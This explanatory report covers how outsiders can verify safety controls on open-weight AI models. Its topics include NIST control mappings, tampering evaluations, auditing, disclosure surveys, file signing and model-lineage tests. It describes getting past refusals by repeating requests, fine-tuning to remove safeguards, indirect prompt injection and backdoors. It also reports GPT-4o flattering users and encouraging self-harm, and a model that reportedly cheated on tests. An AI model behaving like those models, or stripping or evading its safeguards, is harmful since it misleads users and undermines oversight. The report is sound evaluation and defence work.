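# Verifying governance controls on generative AI models whose weights are publicly available

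## Open weights, controls and what counts as verification

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions or trillions of them, and together they determine the text it produces in response to a user's input. A model is closed if the company keeps the weights on its own servers and offers access only through an app or a programming interface (an API). If the company puts the weights on a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, study it or change it.

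Laws, risk-management frameworks and companies' own safety policies set out precautions for the people who build and run generative AI, such as filtering the training data, testing for dangerous capabilities, marking generated content, watching for abuse and withdrawing a faulty model. Many of these precautions are designed for a model held by one company that decides who may use it, which is no longer the case once the weights are published. Publishing the weights also changes who can check whether the precautions were taken, and outsiders can check some of them far better than they could for a closed model.

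### What a download contains

A download consists mostly of weights, with some small files: a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model processes, and usually a licence and a model card, in which the developer describes the model and its intended uses. Downloads can be large. Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion parameters, and TrustList's *Ergo launch*, a directory entry drawn from the model card, lists three download sizes, from 626 gigabytes to 2.22 terabytes.

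Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, so it needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figures for loading the model. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no further training. A model made from a released one in any of these ways is a derivative, and a test result for the original may not hold for it.

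An open-weight model is fully open only if its developer also releases the training data and training code, so that others can see what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, repeat the training. Few developers go that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. Mozilla also describes an exception outside that group, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. With the weights alone, a tester can measure what a model does but has no direct way to look up what went into it.

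### Controls and safeguards

A control is a measure that a framework, law or company policy requires in order to reduce a risk. Development controls apply before release, such as removing documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data. Deployment controls apply while somebody runs the model for users, such as keeping logs of use and suspending accounts that abuse the service. For a closed model, the same company is usually responsible for both. For an open-weight model, the deployer may be someone the developer has never dealt with, such as a hospital, a start-up or one person with a workstation. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations that run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, themselves must also manage access, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement.

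Safeguards against harmful use also differ in where they are applied. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. The most common is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. System-level safeguards are added around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful prompts and answers. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes a similar distinction between "model-based" and "scaffolding-based" strategies, and adds procedural ones such as audits and staged release. Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filter, but AISI still thinks developers should publish filters because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give other companies something to build into their products.

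A filter in the download folder is evidence that the developer supplied one, but nothing in the folder shows whether a particular chatbot built on the model has the filter switched on.

### What changes once the weights are public

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models are hard to control because people can modify copies at will and use them without oversight, and nobody can recall them.

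Modifying a model can disable safeguards built into its weights as well as those around them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that anyone can undo any safeguard with enough data and further training, so the realistic aim of tamper resistance is to make safeguards harder to remove.

Developers cannot oversee how people use a downloaded model on their own machines, because no information about that use is sent back. A developer that keeps its weights closed sees every request that passes through its API, and can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and cut people off.

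To illustrate irrecoverability, Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking down a download page can slow the model's spread, as AISI notes, and a safer replacement may draw users away, but existing copies keep working.

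Openness also has advantages, several of them for verification. Anyone can examine the model's internal activity, fine-tune it and measure what a determined attacker would get out of it, as well as prompt it and read its answers. AISI ranks filtering training data and conducting audits with this kind of full access as the two most important techniques it knows for managing open-weight risk.

Tests of open-weight models are also repeatable. A downloaded file doesn't change, so a second laboratory can run the same test on the same weights and check the first one's result for mistakes. The provider of a closed model can change it at any time, so a result from March may no longer apply in June.

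Open weights also widen the pool of evaluators. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew at least three outside assessments in the autumn of 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published one on 17 September. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) on 29 September. In October the security firm Irregular reported its own tests, which Pogorelec (2026) covered in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A reader might reasonably discount a company's assessment of its rival, but when the weights are public, someone with no stake in the result can repeat the work.

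Anyone can check a model with open weights if they can afford the computing power. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B at lower precision takes eight data-centre graphics processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting is cheaper, but full fine-tuning needs several times as much memory. In practice, governments, companies and well-funded laboratories do the most thorough checks of the largest models.

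### Four questions and three claims

Verification means obtaining evidence, independent of the developer's word, that someone carried out a control or that the control works. When judging a proposed check, it helps to ask exactly what the developer or deployer claims, what evidence bears on that claim, who can obtain the evidence, and how often the check gives the wrong answer.

If a developer announces, "We trained our model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks," a reader could interpret the claim in at least three ways.

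One claim to verify is that refusal training took place. The evidence is the training data, code and logs, all of which the developer holds. Testing the finished model gives only limited evidence, because a model may have learned to refuse from other models' answers in its training data, and refusal training may have failed in a model that doesn't refuse.

Another claim is that the refusals work in the model as released. Anyone who can run the weights can check this by sending harmful requests and counting the refusals. AISI did something close to this in July 2026, when it tested the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled code), but AISI got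 past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Repeating a request is so effective because small failure rates add up. If a model declines a request 90 per cent of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A test that sends each request once would show 90 per cent refusal, which is accurate but badly misleading for someone worried about a patient attacker. Sample size also matters, because a model that refuses all of 300 harmful requests could still comply with 1 per cent of such requests. At that rate, 300 refusals in a row would occur about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers can also make the opposite error and fail a safeguard that held, by counting vague or useless answers as compliance.

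The remaining reading is that the refusals survive modification. The relevant evidence is a tampering evaluation, in which the tester tries to remove the safeguard and then measures what the model will do. Counting refusals in the unmodified model has almost no bearing on this. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a tampering evaluation, but the result depends on how hard the tester tried, and a better attempt might succeed where one failed. AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Developers have seldom published evidence either way. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one frontier open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before launch.

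So the announcement could be true in the first sense, partly true in the second and false in the third. A verifier who doesn't ask which sense the developer means may well confirm only the one that is easiest to check and let readers assume that the announcement is true in the other two.

Verification can depend heavily on who holds the evidence. On 24 October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI said it had reduced the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had not yet published the weights, but it was already selling access, so customers could have run their own benchmarks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, therefore slightly overstated the problem in remarking that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were published. Customers still couldn't establish whether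 the model behind the API was the one Moonshot would later release, or what a modified copy could do. Outsiders could investigate both questions once the weights came out on 4 November. To confirm that the hacking abilities had been reduced, a tester would also need the version from before the curbs for comparison.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How much is at stake depends on how capable the models are. In its July study AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched Opus 4.5,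 which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrated them slightly. In the same month CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6.

Newer estimates of the gap have changed little. In October, the research group Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI concluded in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had "broadly held". On three new simulated networks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Open models have still become much more capable,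 and the open models available in December can do what only closed models could do in the summer.

The lag in general ability looks shorter, at least for the best Chinese model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the leading open-weight models on 3 December and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. A closed model had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days earlier, and the score of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, 177 days earlier.

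These numbers are uncertain because Raschka's method leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, and developers may tune their models to well-known public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests might overstate the gap, because their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the original. Still, doubling Raschka's figure for Kimi gives a lag of only about six months. After roughly that long, a dangerous ability that was subject to a closed developer's monitoring and account bans is also available in a model that anyone can download.

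## Sorting controls by the evidence that could confirm them

Before testing anything, a verifier needs a list of the controls the developer or deployer was supposed to carry out, and some idea of the evidence each one would leave. Two US government documents list many controls, but neither sorts them by how an outsider could confirm them, so the verifier has to work that out for each control.

### The two NIST documents

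*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It supplements a general framework for AI risk that NIST released in 2023. The profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, false answers that a model states confidently, leaks of personal data, and components from suppliers that nobody has properly vetted.

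The profile then suggests 212 actions for managing these risks, grouped under the general framework's four functions. The 58 Govern actions mostly concern policies, responsibilities and contracts. The 39 Map actions establish how people will use a system and what could go wrong, the 72 Measure actions test for the risks, and the 43 Manage actions deal with them. Every action has an identifier. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7 and recommends red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's flaws.

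NIST says that some actions suit developers and others suit deployers, and lets each organisation decide which apply. A missing action is therefore not in itself a breach. The verifier must first establish which actions the organisation promised to carry out, or must carry out under a law or contract.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) has the narrower purpose of helping developers stop people from deliberately using their models to harm public safety or national security. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that has since become CAISI, wrote it. It defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition applies even if safeguards block users from the dangerous abilities,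 so a developer can't take a model outside the guidance just by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

AI 800-1 has seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how the developer manages it, and twenty practices for meeting them. For each practice, the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists documents that would help show what the developer did. A verifier can use these lists to request records.

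AI 800-1 also covers modified models more fully. MS-2.7-007 in the Generative AI Profile lists several attacks for red-teamers to try, including malicious prompts and poisoned training data, but not fine-tuning by an attacker. A developer could carry out that action thoroughly without trying an attack available to anyone who downloads the weights. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends fine-tuning the model, among other methods, to bring out its full abilities during testing (Practice 4.1). It also suggests a margin of safety to account for what attackers may learn after release about misusing or augmenting the model (Practice 5.3).

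Both documents may change. NIST is revising the general framework, according to the home page of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, which still lists the July 2024 profile. AI 800-1 is only a second draft. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST invited comments until 15 March 2025 and said it had revised the text to make it more useful to developers of open models. The technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the draft's status from that date as "processing consultation" in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, and no final version seems to have followed.

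The numbering may change too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) issued a draft on attacks against AI systems under the heading "Super Intelligence", the US government's new label for AI. It is numbered SP 2400-102, whereas the 2023 edition was AI 100-2. Anyone citing an action by its identifier should therefore include the edition.

### Sixteen controls in four classes

A control is checkable from the weights if anyone can test it with the published files alone. It is checkable only with records if the evidence is data, logs or documents that the developer holds. A control that exists only in a particular running service is checkable only at a deployment. Other controls worked only while the developer decided who could use the model, so publishing the weights ended them.

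NIST's wording makes the sorting harder because most of its actions are activities, such as evaluating, documenting or monitoring, and a model's weights contain no record of who evaluated it. For instance, MS-2.6-007 recommends regularly evaluating whether people could bypass a system's safety measures. A verifier can't tell from the weights whether the developer did this regularly, or at all, but can use them to carry out the evaluation. A fresh result is usually better evidence than a statement that somebody once ran a test. The table places an action under "weights" if outsiders can repeat the measurement and the result is what matters. Identifiers without a document number come from AI 600-1.

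| Control | Recommended action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-2.6-007 | Evaluate how people could get round safety measures | Weights | Anyone can attack a downloaded copy and count the successes |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning has not compromised safety controls | Weights | A tester can send the same harmful prompts to the versions before and after fine-tuning |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-team the model for leaks of training data and personal information | Weights | A tester can try to make the model repeat its training text |
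| MS-2.11-001 | Run benchmarks for bias and hateful content | Weights | Outsiders can repeat the benchmark on the same file |
| GV-1.2-001 | Set policies for documenting the origin and history of training data | Records | The policies and the data's history are in the developer's own documents |
| MS-2.8-002 | Document the instructions given to data annotators or red-teamers | Records | Nobody can reconstruct the instructions from the finished model |
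| AI 800-1, Practice 1.2 | Before training, list who might misuse the model and how | Records | Only a dated document can show that the list came first |
| MG-3.2-005 | Use content filters | Deployment | Each deployer decides whether to run a filter |
| MG-3.2-006 | Monitor generated content in real time and alert staff to problems | Deployment | Monitoring takes place on the deployer's systems |
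| MP-5.1-003 | Consider telling users that a service uses generative AI | Deployment | The notice appears in the app or website |
| GV-1.7-001 | Have a way to deactivate systems when necessary | Ended by release | The developer can't switch off other people's copies |
| AI 800-1, Practice 3.2 | Keep unauthorised people from obtaining the model | Ended by release | Publication gives everyone the weights |
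| MG-3.1-004 | Review training data for dangerous or protected material and remove it where appropriate | Records and weights | Records show what the developer removed, and tests show what the model still knows |
| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against a range of attacks | Weights and records | Anyone can attack the model, but only records show what the developer tried before release |
| MS-2.7-005 | Measure how reliably watermarks, signatures and similar methods identify content | Weights and deployment | The mark may come from the weights or from software around them |
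| AI 800-1, Practice 6.1 | Monitor for misuse | Deployment and ended by release | A host can watch its own users, but nobody can watch every copy |

Tests on the weights vary in how conclusive they are. A bias benchmark (MS-2.11-001) produces a score that a second laboratory can reproduce. A leak test (MS-2.10-001) can show that a model leaks training data more firmly than it can rule this out. If a tester enters the opening of a private letter and the model completes it word for word, that is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. If the model writes something else, the tester may have chosen the wrong letter or the wrong prompt. To check whether fine-tuning has damaged safeguards (MS-2.7-008), the tester needs both the original and the fine-tuned model and must be sure that the second was made from the first.

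Almost all of the 58 Govern actions, which make up more than a quarter of the profile, have to be confirmed from records. Testing a model cannot show whether its developer protects whistleblowers (GV-2.1-005) or had a plan to halt development if the risk became unacceptable (GV-1.3-007). Regulators can obtain some records, for instance under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company buying a closed model may be able to negotiate a contract that lets it evaluate the supplier's processes, as GV-6.1-006 recommends. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets a licence but no right to evaluate the developer's processes.

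Some controls on a deployed model are easier to check from outside than others. Any user can see whether a chatbot carries a notice that it is AI, and can learn something about a filter by sending it prompts. Monitoring is harder to detect, because a service that analyses every answer may look the same to users as one that analyses none. A verifier would need the deployer's logs, or would have to send suspicious requests and see whether anyone reacted. Confirming the controls on one service also doesn't confirm them on another, even if both run the same weights.

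The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledges that some controls end with release. An appendix to AI 800-1 notes that options for rolling back a model are "severely limited" once its weights are widely available, and the document's objective on unauthorised access is qualified with "if necessary". The weights are no longer secret after publication, but securing them still matters before then, because a theft would cut short any testing or gradual release the developer had planned.

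A developer that loses a control still has some of the responsibilities connected with it. For example, a developer that can't recall a faulty model can still warn its users, and anyone can check whether it did. NIST's MG-2.4-001 recommends a plan for telling people when and why a system is being withdrawn and what to use instead, and it explicitly includes open-source models.

### Controls that belong in two classes

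MG-3.1-004, on reviewing training data, is hard to place because filtering happens before training but should have an effect that anyone can measure afterwards. The direct evidence is the developer's filter settings and logs of removed data. If the filter worked, the finished model should also do poorly on questions about the filtered subject, which a tester can check.

A gap in a model's knowledge does not by itself prove that the developer filtered the training data. A model may do badly on questions about dangerous viruses because its developer filtered the data, because the data never contained much virology, or because later training suppressed the knowledge. Nor does a knowledgeable model prove that the developer skipped the filtering, since filters can fail. Casper and colleagues review research in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological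 weapons, but they also cite a study that found one version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that the outcome may depend on details of implementation, and add that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often omit from model cards how much data they filtered or how much computing power they used to do it.

Test conditions also matter. In one study that Casper and colleagues discuss, a model trained without material on biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when its prompt included a suitable text, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A tester who asks questions without reference material would find the gap in the model's knowledge but might overestimate how well it protects against someone with a search engine. An evaluator therefore needs the records to confirm that filtering took place, and tests with and without reference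 material to measure how much it helped.

Outsiders can red-team an open-weight model (MS-2.7-007) as thoroughly as they like, but their tests can't confirm a developer's claim that it red-teamed the model before release. Even if true, that claim conveys little without details, because a weekend's work by generalists and two months' work by specialists could both end with no serious flaws found. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends documenting each team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, access and time (Practice 4.2). It also advises developers to compare the team with a realistic attacker and, if the team has less time or skill, to compensate by making its task easier.

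Some of the attacks that MS-2.7-007 covers also depend on the software around the model. In an indirect prompt injection, for instance, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system will read. Whether the attack does any damage depends partly on what the system can do, such as send email or run code, which varies between deployments.

Content provenance is information about where content came from and how it has changed. MS-2.7-005 recommends measuring the false positive and false negative rates of methods such as watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated content. Casper and colleagues explain that some watermarks depend on a special procedure for generating the output and leave the weights unchanged, so users can switch them off. Others come from the weights themselves. A tester can check a watermark in the weights by generating many samples from a downloaded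 copy of the model and running the detector on them, if the developer has released the detector. If the watermark comes from the generating procedure, or if an app attaches a signature to its files instead, the tester has to check each service separately.

Monitoring for misuse (Practice 6.1) is still partly possible after the weights are published. The developer can no longer see what most users do, but a company that hosts the model can monitor its own customers, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to ask distribution channels to do this and share what they find. For published weights, it also recommends that developers give people a way to report misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions designed for harmful purposes. A verifier can check that the reporting channel exists and that somebody answers it, but not how much misuse it misses, because the developer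 has no total to compare the reports with.

The division between weights and records also applies outside security. MS-2.12-003 recommends measuring or estimating the environmental impact, such as energy and water use, of training, fine-tuning and running models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can meter the electricity it uses per answer. The developer or its data-centre supplier has the meter readings for training. An outsider can roughly estimate training energy from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, but can get only the number of parameters from the download.

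### What the weights give an auditor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent auditors check AI companies' safety and security claims using information the companies don't publish. It argues that public disclosure isn't enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The proposal covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. The leading open-weight models trail by about half a year, so the proposal would cover their developers too.

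The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

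Brundage and colleagues write that auditors may need access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, among other things. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the full internals of the released version. This is deeper technical access than most outside assessors of closed models have, since Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. But the download includes none of the other items they list. Earlier versions of the model are usually missing too, so it may be impossible to tell what a particular stage of training changed.

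If a laboratory finds that an open-weight model gives substantial help with attacks on industrial control systems, it can publish the result and others can confirm it. Finding out whether the developer saw the same result before release and decided to go ahead would require reading the decision records or questioning the people involved. AI 800-1 recommends that developers document their basis for judging that a release keeps the risk of misuse within acceptable limits (Practice 5.3). The download also lacks the company's incident history, including earlier thefts, reports of misuse and warnings from staff.

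Access to the weights is also more useful for auditing some subjects than others. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Someone who downloads the weights can study the first two in depth. The weights contain almost nothing about how well the company protects its users' data, and studying addiction requires evidence about people as well as the model.

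For these reasons, even an excellent study of the weights has no obvious place on the AAL scale. It can support conclusions about the model's behavior without relying on the company's word, which is unusual at the lower levels, but it would support almost no conclusions about the company.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company updates the model, the software or both. They therefore want every finding to state its conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Measurements of downloaded weights avoid this problem because the company's updates don't change the downloaded copy, but a conclusion that the model is safe can still lapse if someone finds a better way to remove its safeguards.

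### What developers disclose

Most people outside a company must rely on the records it chooses to publish. To find out what those records contain, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models. Using Hugging Face download figures as of 15 October 2025, they picked the ten organisations with the most total downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year. They took each organisation's most downloaded model, counting a family with shared documentation as one model. The ten models were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite-3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5.

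Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in each model's documents and recorded how much space each safeguard got, from no mention to a dedicated section or paper. The documents for six of the ten models mentioned selecting or filtering data for safety. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on it, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 had a paragraph, and Granite-3.3 had a section. Casper and colleagues note that some of these passages concern data for later safety training, so not all six are evidence of filtering before the main training run.

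Of the ten models, only gpt-oss came with a tampering evaluation, which was in a separate paper. None of the ten had documentation of training to resist tampering, staged release, or methods for tracing the model and its derivatives. Safeguards were no better documented for image and video generators. Of six that other researchers had linked to deepfakes, only FLUX and Wan2.x had documentation of selecting data for safety, and neither had documentation of the other four safeguards.

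Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer did nothing. Developers may have used these methods without writing about them, or may have found that no effective method was available. The survey also measures descriptions by length, so a vague paragraph counts for more than two precise sentences. It leaves out separate safety filters, such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, which some of the same companies released alongside their models. It stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover the much more capable open-weight models of 2026.

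A developer's silence matters less when others can produce the evidence. If a developer publishes no tampering evaluation, outsiders can run their own without knowing how the developer trained the model. Staged release tends to leave public evidence, such as Moonshot's sale of access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights, but only the company knows what it learned in between.

Missing information about training data is harder to make up for. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that, where possible, developers publish their data sources and their criteria for selecting and filtering data (Practice 7.1), yet four of the ten models in the survey came with no mention of selecting data for safety. No test of those four models can reveal which documents, if any, their developers removed.

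## Confirming which model you have

When outsiders test published weights, their results apply only to the files they tested. If a laboratory downloads an altered copy, or a newer version under the same name, its measurements may be accurate but not apply to the model it meant to test.

A hash and a signature are usually enough to confirm that a model is an unmodified release. They can't identify a derivative, because even a tiny change to a file gives it a new hash. For derivatives and models of unknown origin, a verifier has to compare weights or answers statistically.

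### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a download matches the hash of the developer's file, the two files are identical.

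Large models come as many files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing every file's hash in a manifest. Users can then check only the files they need, for instance if a repository offers the same model in several formats. The guide advises checking right after the download and ideally again just before loading the model into memory.

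A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the source of the reference hash. Someone who can replace the weights on a download page can probably replace the hash beside them, so a verifier should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or an earlier evaluator's report. The same link can also lead to different files on different days, because a version name like "main" refers to whatever the publisher uploaded last. *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* warns that a clean file at such a link may not stay clean. Evaluators can avoid confusion by publishing the exact revision and hashes of the files they tested. A mismatch does not prove tampering, since an interrupted download or a conversion to another format also changes the hash.

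A digital signature ties the manifest to a publisher. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the key's holder signed exactly that list of hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for this, which a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with industry partners. The signing program hashes the files, writes the manifest, signs it and saves the signature separately, so the format of the weights doesn't matter. The user's program checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and accepts the model only if all of them match.

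Publishers can sign models with long-lived keys or use Sigstore, a system of short-lived certificates that reduces the harm from a leaked key. To verify a Sigstore signature, the user enters the identity they expect and the provider that confirms it, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show. A user who doesn't check the identity gains little, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under another name.

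A valid signature shows that a particular publisher vouched for these files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model is safe. The *Primer* points out that a signed file can contain a planted backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. Publishers can also sign statements about how they trained a model or how it scored on a benchmark. The signature identifies who made the statement, but the statement may be false, in which case CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that publisher less. A malicious insider could also swap the weights between training and publication, so CoSAI recommends signing as soon as the model exists and again on release.

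Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle among the platforms that have integrated the format, but describes only a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Without a signature, a verifier has to rely on the name of the account that uploaded the model. OpenSSF notes that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended when they trained it.

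### The rest of the repository

Two people can run identical weights and get different behaviour, because the small files that accompany the weights affect what the model receives and how software runs it. A verifier who checks only the weights can miss these differences.

A wrong setting in the configuration file may make a good model perform badly, and an altered tokenizer can give the model input that doesn't match what the user typed. The chat template is a short program that puts the conversation in the format used in training, and it may add default instructions. Someone could edit it to add an instruction to every conversation, or to remove one about safety, without changing the hashes of the weights. All of these are text files, so a verifier can compare them line by line with the developer's originals.

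Weights saved in pickle, an older Python format, can run malicious commands when loaded. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. CoSAI suggests that an organisation's policy might ban pickle files altogether. Some repositories also include Python code for an unusual architecture. A verifier should read this code before running it, and preferably run it on an isolated machine with no stored passwords or network access.

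Hosting platforms scan for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. The *Primer* considers a clean scan useful but not sufficient reason to trust a model, since it doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the custom code or that the model card is truthful. The *Primer* recommends recording the exact revision of every component and the software that loads them. Careful inspection can show what a template or script does, but not what the weights have learned, because nobody can interpret billions of numbers by reading them.

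### Testing whether two models are related

Many models reach a verifier with no reliable record of their origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face and cites an earlier measurement that more than 60 per cent of the models there have no documented parent. Uploaders can leave the parent field empty, and nobody verifies what they enter.

The raw distance between two models' weights can be a misleading test of whether one descends from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) compares Llama 2 with other models of the same design. Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2, was 189 units away, while three unrelated models were only 115 to 145 units away. Llemma was farther away because it had gone through so much further training.

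*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by providing a baseline for the distance. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results the layer combines. Their order is arbitrary. Developers start training from random numbers, so the unit in position 7 could as easily have ended up in position 700, and shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Fine-tuning normally preserves the order, however, so unit 7 in a derivative still resembles unit 7 in its parent.

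To test whether model B is related to model A, a tester can make 99 copies of A, shuffle the hidden units of each copy at random, and rank the original and the copies by how close they are to B. If A and B are unrelated, the original order of A's hidden units has no special connection with B, so the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If B comes from A, the original should be the closest.

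The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated. If k of the T copies are closer to B than the original is, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1). With 99 copies, that gives 0.01 if none is closer and 0.05 if four are. The p-value can't fall below 0.01 with 99 copies, even if B is an exact duplicate of A, and reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies. Zhu and colleagues got that minimum of 0.01 when they ran the test on Llama 2 and Llemma.

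They also devised a test that needs less computation and can produce much smaller p-values. It pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar unit in B. In related models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, while in unrelated models the pairing is random. A rank correlation measures how ordered the pairing is and gives a p-value for each layer, and the tester then combines these p-values. Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. For the related pairs whose unit-pairing results they report, the p-values were too small for a computer's standard number format.

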